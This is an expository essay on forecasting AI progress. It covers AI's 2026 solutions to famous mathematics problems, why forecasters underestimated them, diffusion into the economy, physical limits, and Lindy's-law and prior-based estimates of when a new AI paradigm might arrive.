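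Ranking problems by mentions measures fame, which isn't quite the same as difficulty, but it excludes problems that few people had tried to solve. Including those can distort a count. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 entries on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years before, but the list had still marked them as open.

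Many of the 2026 results came on one day, 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 percent of them and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly finding lucky exceptions to false conjectures. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, worked with internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how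 the prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Forecasters had not expected such a result so soon. Many of their predictions concern the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had already solved one of the others. The forecasts in the table come from a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, cited in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), and from a panel of 339 experts, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025).

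| Forecasters | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind around 2054 (median) |
| 17 Metaculus users | Question opened October 2024 | AI solves a Millennium problem by December 2035 (median) |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps: 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | August–September 2025 | The same: 20.5% by 2030 |

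Some of these forecasts were less wrong than they look, because the questions had strict conditions. Metaculus requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. LEAP requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication, so even the Navier–Stokes solution can't count before late 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027 because of this rule, but 40 percent for 2030.

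In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt offered three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not write number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would be the judge. At those odds, he would break even if he had a 25 percent chance of losing. In January 2026 he still rated the models' ability at "about the level of a contest problem". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* calls that view obsolete by May. He conceded the bet in August.

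In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt explains that he expected models to do mathematics in a more human way. In 2025 they already knew far more than any mathematician but seemed to lack other skills that good research requires. Some of those skills were easier to acquire than he thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with superhuman strengths. He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work in August covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. Experience with people is a poor guide to what models can do, because a model may have only some of the abilities that usually occur together in a person.

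### Whether a trend line foresaw it

Extrapolation could have predicted the test scores quite well. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers, the best score was 2 percent around the end of 2024 and 40.7 percent a year later. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent drawn through those two points reaches about 90 percent by September 2026, and Todd puts the actual score for that month at 94 percent. But the forecast depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent shortly after the 2 percent result, and a curve that starts from there reaches only 55 percent.

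On the LEAP panel, Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. He attributes his low forecasts partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had also assumed that a score that had risen from 2 to 4 percent would later rise from 10 to 12, when steady growth on a logarithmic scale would have taken it from 10 to 20.

Even a forecaster who predicted FrontierMath scores perfectly would still have had to judge what they implied for open problems. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he suspected a large gap between answering difficult questions and having new insights. No data existed on the size of that gap. The LEAP forecasters had to make the same judgment, and Mayland did not know how relevant the tests were to problems that require deep thought over very long periods.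 He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. That estimate was off by only a few months, although a competitor solved one first.

The trend was a useful warning that something was about to change in mathematics, and most people gave it too little weight. But it could not show which problems AI would solve, or in what order. Before proving the Riemann hypothesis, AI proved a weaker version that excludes exceptions from part of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes another mathematician who had thought of the weaker result as "complete science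 fiction". The full proof followed about six weeks later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the proof around 2035.

### Slow diffusion or rapid effects

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that sceptics twenty years ago said it would be time to panic when AI solved Millennium problems. They pictured this happening when AI was on the verge of taking over the world. The ability arrived decades before many researchers expected, but in October 2026 Todd still reported no large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted.

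Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, getting individuals to use them, and spreading them through the economy. The last stage depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits can change. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came around forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity and retrained their workers.

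Test results can also mislead people about how useful an AI system is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate during development. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly in medicine and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm, and think they have good reason to.

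Others think AI will spread faster than electricity did, because a developer can copy a trained model instantly and AI can do some of the work of adapting businesses to it. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Rewriting old software is one of the jobs that make organisations slow to change. They also argue that even if the best models stop improving, falling costs could bring "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work machines can already do becomes a cheap, standard commodity. They say this may not happen quickly, because tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks and developers might spend much of the new computing power on research instead of serving customers.

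The evidence so far supports different answers for different effects. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive dates, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. AI assisted with 5.7 percent of working time at the end of 2025, which is still a small share but more than the 4 percent that most LEAP forecasters had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that AI sales measure how much companies are buying, not how far they have reorganised around it.

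Forecasters can also extrapolate trends in the diffusion of AI. Mayland compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly into the world. To forecast the use of self-driving taxis, he started from their 0.27 percent share of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024 and assumed that it would double every year, which gives 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The LEAP experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 percent, and Mayland suspects that they gave too little weight to regulation and physical obstacles. His forecast does not depend on an estimate of how intelligent the cars will be, but a serious accident or a change in the law could break the trend.

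*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests several tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. Another is whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These two tests could easily give opposite results. AI might improve just as the models predict and become able to do a whole profession's work, while an unexpected breakthrough might have little effect outside a laboratory.

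Some effects can occur before most organisations adopt AI. *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's October release, a security expert at Johns Hopkins University warned that "We might lose public key cryptography". This kind of encryption protects online banking and much other internet traffic. It relies on certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, taking impossibly long to solve. If AI found a fast method, one attacker could use it immediately, while banks and governments might need years to replace their systems, so slow diffusion would make the damage worse. Records of AI progress cannot show whether a fast method exists, because that is a fact about mathematics. As with human language, the largest effects may be ones that nobody would think to look for in measurements of ability.

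### How many steps a transformation needs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, quantified the gap between AI's abilities and its effects. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Besides inventing the right algorithms, people would have to make AI cheap to run, build capable robots, greatly expand the production of chips and power, and avoid delays from regulation, war and other causes. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The estimates ranged from 16 to 95 percent, and their product was 0.4 percent.

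As with a ten-step task, the probabilities are multiplied together, so the result is very sensitive to each one. If every step had a 90 percent chance, the total would be 35 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any list of ten probabilities will produce a low number, but they argue that they have accounted for how one success makes another more likely. The list is a good reminder that inventing an algorithm does not automatically put robots in factories. It is less useful for judging the chance of at least one large effect, because some effects, such as broken encryption, would require very few of the ten steps.

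### Physical and computational limits

Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and warn against assuming that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. Physics sets some limits that more intelligence can't remove. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in the initial measurements grow roughly exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days, because the errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings.

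Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar barriers in human affairs. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This claim is bolder than the one about weather because nobody has measured well how predictable or persuadable people are.

Limits on computing hardware are more precise but very distant. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

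minimum energy = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A leading AI chip uses roughly 10<sup>−12</sup> joules per arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times as much. Each operation involves many bits, but even at a thousand bits per operation, there would still be room for chips to become more than 100,000 times as efficient.

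Engineering limits are closer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, citing the physics of transistors, expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient and energy-efficient within 15 years. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would make it more than 400 times as cost-efficient over the same period. The effect on AI depends on how much computation human-level intelligence needs, and estimates of that differ widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the human brain at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Cotra's figure of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a brain's computation from birth to adulthood implies about 10<sup>15</sup> a second, at least 100,000 times less. Given this disagreement, we could not predict when human-level AI will be affordable even if we knew the exact limit on hardware.

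The theory of computation has similar gaps. There are around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games of chess, so no computer will ever examine them all, yet chess programs beat every human player. Results about hard problems usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, but a delivery company only needs a good route for tomorrow. Even when predicting a process requires running every step, people may be able to get the outcome they want without predicting the details. Several supposed limits are also unproved assumptions. For example, the exponential time hypothesis holds that certain logical puzzles become exponentially harder as they grow. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among the work that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced in 2026.

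Examining a particular activity often gives tighter bounds on AI's effects. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years go on trials in which doctors wait to see what happens to patients. If AI made everything else instantaneous, development would still take six years. Regulators could shorten the trials by accepting fewer patients or earlier signs of success, so a forecaster would also have to predict whether they will.

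## If AI needs a new paradigm, how far off is it?

The physical limits on computing are distant, but many critics think AI will reach the limits of its current methods much sooner. A popular argument is that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far off. Whether that follows depends on what is missing and how quickly researchers could find it.

### What critics think is missing

Many AI researchers think present methods are not enough to reach AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They were judging the methods of early 2025 at the latest, before most large-scale reasoning training took place.

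Critics disagree about what current AI lacks. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say and have no goals in the world. In his view, such a model can't learn from experience as an animal does, because it gets no feedback from what happens next on whether what it said was right. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that Genewein and colleagues cite in favour of scaling, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He suspects that language models will eventually be beaten in the same way, because they depend on human text.

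Yann LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen in physical surroundings. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus, who has long argued for explicit symbols and rules, expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

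Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks the problem is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. Readers who discussed his argument on Astral Codex Ten summarise it as the claim that a system built to imitate can't become one that really keeps learning. One reader replied that developers train a new model every couple of months anyway and have little reason to pay for continual learning yet. If so, its absence is poor evidence that they couldn't build it. Another warned that a partial solution might be worthless, because a system that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task.

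Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the most awkward case for the sceptical argument because he agrees that something is missing and still expects AGI soon. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes him as saying that systems can play Go at champion level but couldn't have invented it, and that they are "still pretty far away" from such creativity. In the same interview he put AGI three to five years off. In June 2026 he added memory to the list, including the ability to consolidate what a system has learned without forgetting it, according to 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). His forecast that month was still three to five years, give or take one. By October it was two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He runs a company that sells AI, so readers should discount his optimism somewhat, but his position is consistent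 because he thinks researchers will find the missing pieces quickly.

Whether that is plausible depends on whether the missing pieces are evolutions of the present recipe or paradigm shifts. Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe falls short of human-level AGI. But they class most of the items on these lists as evolutions, because large numbers of researchers are already working on them with the biggest models. They expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when evolution reaches its limit. Such shifts might include analog hardware or training that starts with reinforcement learning instead of human text.

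Genewein and colleagues also name some faults that might force a paradigm shift, including hallucinations and the ease with which hidden instructions in a document can hijack a model. These faults may come from training on huge collections of existing text, in which case no added component would remove them. Both have eased somewhat as models improved, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether that will continue.

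### The abstraction barrier

Better memory would not remove another suspected limit, called the abstraction barrier. Models learn from texts written by people who had already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The hypothesis is that systems trained on such texts can recombine concepts but can't form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

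Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but all the science in it dates from before Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is surely right, but no person could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries and thousands of people with steadily better instruments. The example shows that concepts build on one another. It would show that machines can't form them only if the machine had to take just the next step and failed.

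If the barrier is real, it changes what forecasters should extrapolate. New concepts have to be tested in the real world, and chemical reactions and living things can't be hurried. Genewein and colleagues suggest that progress might then follow the pace of experiments rather than the growth of computing power. They also think large numbers of fast, cooperating systems might far surpass human organisations even if no single system ever crossed the barrier.

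*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a narrower version of the argument, using three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction generalises a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that AI is good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction. But Einstein had very few observations to generalise from when he developed general relativity, and he couldn't deduce its axioms because they were his starting point. Zahavy concludes that a language model could plausibly work out the theory's consequences if given the axioms, but is "structurally incapable" of the jump that produces them. Like LeCun, Zahavy proposes a world model that simulates physical situations as the remedy.

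An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gives this some support. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes how they gave an AI model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but never found the law of gravitation. Instead, it came up with a different incorrect law for each system. But a general system that can write down a formula, test it in code and try again has options that this specialised model lacked.

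### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, as translated in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs.

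The 1911 date makes the task easier than it looks. By then Einstein had published special relativity, noticed that a falling person feels no weight, and predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts by slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so a model could check a candidate theory against existing measurements.

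As a test for AGI, though, it is very severe, because hardly anybody could pass it. A system might count as AGI in the usual sense and still never produce anything like general relativity. The test suits Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, but it's a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most jobs.

Several groups have trained "vintage" models on old text. 张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on material from before 1900 and gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. At one point its output included the idea that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model couldn't develop the idea further, and its output mostly imitated the style of old physics books. It also failed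 when Hla gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English from before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question but report no attempt at relativity. They did try to teach talkie to program from a few examples. Its training text contained almost nothing about digital computers, and it managed only one-line programs and small edits. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

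Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard. Talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and that the United Nations existed, because misdated documents and modern introductions had slipped in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model and similar ones on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models generally kept to their cut-off dates, but the paper warns that this doesn't rule out leaks, since even a correct answer about an early event may come from a modern account of it. Leaks would cast doubt on a pass, and they make the failures so far look slightly worse, because the models may have failed even with help from later text.

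The failures are still weak evidence, because the models are so small, and nobody can yet run the Einstein test on a large enough one. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training talkie took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which most Claude models released in 2026 stayed under, is about 5,000 times as large. Old text is also full of errors from automatic transcription, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw output learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. But the original ChatGPT couldn't have proved an important new theorem even with the whole modern literature to learn from, so there's no reason to expect its 1911 equivalent to find general relativity.

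More modest discoveries are easier to test. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) trained language models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, then compared the proposals with data from after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Models made a greater number of exact rediscoveries when their training data contained a higher share of facts that appear only once. So current methods can go at least slightly beyond their training data. But a new formula combines known elements in a known notation, which nobody who believes in an abstraction barrier would expect to be hard.

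### What the mathematical results of 2026 count for

The famous open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026 are much stronger evidence. A defender of the barrier can reply that mathematics is mostly deduction. Mathematicians had already stated the problems and defined the terms, and a computer can check a proof without data from the world. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

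But hard proofs usually need new intermediate ideas. In May 2026 AI refuted an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan, whose orbit experiment counts in favour of the sceptics, called this a real conceptual advance. The system had introduced some small new abstractions, built from ideas already in the literature, rather than simply searching until it hit on an answer.

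So the strong claim, that these systems can only repeat what people have written, can no longer be defended. They may still be unable to look at messy observations, decide which oddity deserves years of attention, and invent the concepts to explain it, but this weaker claim has not been properly tested. VentureBeat lists a candidate framework for quantum gravity among November's AI-assisted results. If the framework held up, it would come much closer to what Hassabis has in mind than any proof.

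People who say AI needs a new paradigm have had to keep revising what it needs one for, because confident lists of things present methods will never do have soon needed correcting. They could still be right about whatever remains.

### Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander grants the sceptics' premise that AI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one should take to arrive. To answer, he relies on Lindy's law, which he recommends only for someone who knows nothing useful about what keeps a process going.

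The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a period will last *T* years in all, and we come across it at a random moment, after *a* years. The fraction of the period that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The period has more than *t* years left if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, or in other words if that fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *t*). So

chance of lasting more than *t* further years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

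Alexander illustrates the intuition with geysers in an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives a 60/70, or 86 percent, chance of an eruption within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

The chance falls to one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median wait is as long as the period so far. A successor has a 25 percent chance of arriving by the time *t* reaches *a*/3. Applied to dates from Alexander's list of landmarks, this gives:

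| Last advance of this size | Years ago | 25% chance of another within | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 531 years |

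Alexander uses the two middle rows. If LeCun is right that language models were a wrong turn, AGI needs an advance about as big as the transformer. If the mistake goes deeper, it needs one as big as deep learning. Either way, there is a 25 percent chance of such an advance within three to five years, which is about as long as people who trust language models expect AGI to take. So the need for a new paradigm is no reason to treat AGI as too remote to matter.

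The argument counts against complacency, but it leaves more room for scepticism than its title suggests. By the same formula, an advance on the scale of deep learning is as likely to come after 2042 as before. The argument doesn't contradict somebody who says "probably not before 2040, but I wouldn't rule out 2030".

### Which discovery starts the clock

The estimate depends heavily on which row of the table is used, and the formula doesn't determine which row is right. Alexander includes deep learning because the brain is itself a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. If that's wrong, and the missing piece is as fundamental as neural networks with several layers, the median becomes 2085. If reasoning training already counts as a new paradigm, as Erdil thinks, the count restarts from 2024.

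It is also hard to estimate when a new paradigm will arrive because people recognise landmark advances only in retrospect. In 2018, few would have listed the transformer alongside deep learning as a landmark, so an equally large advance might already have happened without anyone recognising it.

The formula also ignores earlier waits. By Alexander's dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning, and another 16 have passed since, which makes one new paradigm in 59 years. If 59 years is the average wait and a new paradigm is equally likely to arrive in any year, the median wait from now is 41 years, with a 25 percent chance of an arrival within 17. This is much later than Lindy's law implies from the same list. But this calculation also has a serious weakness, because very few people worked on neural networks for most of those 43 years.

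The next paradigm also might not be the one AGI needs. Lindy's law estimates the time until any advance as big as the transformer, whereas sceptics say AGI needs a particular thing that language models lack. If a new advance has an even chance of supplying it, the 25 percent chance of an advance within three years becomes a roughly 12 percent chance of the right one.

The shape of the formula matters little for the early dates but a lot for the late ones. The formula describes a Pareto distribution, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming one means in the case of AI. An exponential distribution with the same nine-year median reaches 25 percent after 3.7 years instead of 3, but it reaches 90 percent after 30 years instead of 81. The Pareto tail is so long that the average wait is infinite, so Alexander's phrase "on average" is true only of the median. His headline figure holds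 up under a different distribution, but the 81-year figure is unreliable.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson had worked out a more careful version of this reasoning in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what probability someone should assign to AGI if they knew only when people had started trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and how often comparable projects succeed. He called the answer a semi-informative prior, a starting estimate that should be adjusted in light of other evidence.

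In the simplest version, every year since the field's founding conference in 1956 counts as a failed attempt. The forecaster chooses *p*, the chance that someone in 1956 should have given to success in the very first year. After *n* failures, the formula is

chance of success within *t* years = *t* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *t*)

Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious goals of science and technology and preferred a *p* of around 1 in 300. Given 64 failed attempts by 2020, this implies a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He also tried counting researchers' working years and growth in computing power as attempts. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

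Lindy's law is an extreme case of the same formula. Setting *p* to 1 makes the first two terms cancel and leaves *t*/(*n* + *t*), which is Lindy's chance that a period ends within *t* years. Davidson had good reason to want a smaller *p*, because applying Lindy's law to the search for AGI amounts to starting out certain in 1956 that the first year would succeed, and lowering that estimate only as years passed without success.

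The rules now give very different answers for the next ten years:

| Rule | What it predicts | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's, counting years, *p* = 1/300 | AGI | 3% |
| Lindy's law from 1956 | AGI | 13% |
| Lindy's law from 2010 | An advance like deep learning | 38% |
| Lindy's law from 2017 | An advance like the transformer | 53% |

The rows are forecasts of different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But the top two leave out everything AI has achieved since 1956, so their odds for 2026 are the same as they would be after seventy years of total failure, which is strange. Davidson offered the method as a starting point. For anyone who thinks present systems already have most of what AGI needs, Alexander's estimate makes more sense, because it covers only the time needed to develop what is missing.

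### More researchers and harder problems

Davidson's idea of counting work instead of years deals with part of what Lindy's law leaves out. Suppose the number of AI researchers has long grown by 10 percent a year. Lindy's law, applied to total years of work, then gives about a 9 percent chance of success in every calendar year, because each year adds the same proportion to the work already done. The median wait is about seven years, and the enormous tail of very long waits disappears.

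But ideas may get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding by Bloom and others that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, or roughly 7 percent more every year. If a new AI paradigm gets harder to find at the same rate, 10 percent annual growth in researchers increases effective research effort by less than 3 percent a year, and the median wait goes from seven years to about 25. Alexander thinks that across science, growth in researchers has usually cancelled out the growing difficulty, so advances come at roughly even intervals. He expects them to come faster in AI, because the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will add to it.

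Genewein and colleagues calculate that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips. But this would speed up only the thinking, and a promising idea would still need experiments, some of them large.

The sceptic has a neater objection, which Alexander doesn't address. If language models can't form new concepts, even a million copies couldn't find the concept needed to replace them. They could only help by testing people's ideas faster. That could still help a great deal, because testing has often been the slow part. For decades, few people could afford to try neural networks at a useful size.

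### Where a new paradigm would start

A discovery may take time to matter. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers spent most of those years scaling up and won't have to do it again. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company willing to bet on it could almost immediately give it enough computing power for a model the size of a human brain.

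This holds if the new method runs on the same chips and learns from data that companies already have. The transformer met both conditions. LeCun's and Sutton's proposals may not meet the second, because a system that learns by acting in the physical world has to wait for the results of its actions. A method that needs analog hardware would not meet the first, and progress would then be limited by how fast factories could produce that hardware.

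Alexander's last, more ambitious claim is that progress would stall only briefly if scaling stopped working. He says new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning computing power into results. While language models still improve with scale, companies don't need a replacement and won't risk much on one. If scaling fails, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try existing proposals, until one works and progress resumes where it stopped, at about the same rate. On this view, extrapolation is accurate even if the method behind the trend has to change, because successive S-curves can add up to a straight line.

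OpenAI's record is a fair example, since reasoning training kept its test scores rising while pretraining stalled. But reasoning training was an addition to the existing recipe, and many people at several companies had been working on it. The claim is plausible for what Genewein and colleagues call evolutions, but much less so for a paradigm shift, because the idea that works may not have been proposed yet. Companies that have no reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling works would also start the search late, although LeCun's company and a few others have already begun.

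The new method also does not have to start at the level where the old one stopped. It could start well below that level and need years to catch up. If it uses data or energy far more efficiently, it could instead start well above it, and progress would then exceed the forecast.

As long as companies expect a return on their spending, AI progress is unlikely to stall for lack of money the way the airspeed record did. Researchers running out of ideas is harder to rule out, because Alexander's list of landmarks has none between 1967 and 2010.

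## How forecasters allow for changes they cannot foresee

Forecasters can allow for unknown discoveries by widening the range of dates, giving the trend an explicit chance of breaking, or treating earlier upheavals as data. They can also set the trend aside and ask what the goal requires. Governments have to plan without an agreed date, so they often use scenarios.

### Errors that grow with distance

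Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how fast simple extrapolations go wrong. They used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

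Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model. If solar panels become unexpectedly cheap one year, later progress starts from the lower price. Someone who fits a straight line to the whole record instead assumes the price will return to the line.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average change over the last *m* years and add it to the latest cost once for each year ahead. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the estimated slope is slightly off and the mistake grows every year. At a horizon of *τ* years, the two sources together give

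error variance ∝ *τ* + *τ*²/*m*

With *m* = 10, the right-hand side is 1.1 at one year and 20 at ten years. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 4.3 times as large at ten years as at one. Once the horizon exceeds the length of the record, errors in the slope add more to the variance than new shocks do. METR's time-horizon record covers about seven years, so in a ten-year forecast based on it, a misjudged slope would account for nearly 60 percent of the variance even if nothing about AI changed.

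Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with distance about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula implied. Shocks tend to come in runs, so a good year is often followed by another. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well, and they found little sign that extreme errors were more common than predicted. Their records include several clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the data there are thin.

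The same error in forecasting a technology's cost shifts the predicted date less when the cost is falling faster. In these records, the cost of transistors fell by about 40 percent a year and that of solar panels by about 10 percent. With ten years of history, the simple formula gives a typical error for ten-year forecasts equal to about two years of progress for transistors and nearly seven for solar panels. AI improves faster than almost any technology in the data, but faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so speed alone doesn't make AI's forecast dates reliable.

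The test probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is, because it excluded technologies that a forecaster at the time couldn't have known to exclude. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

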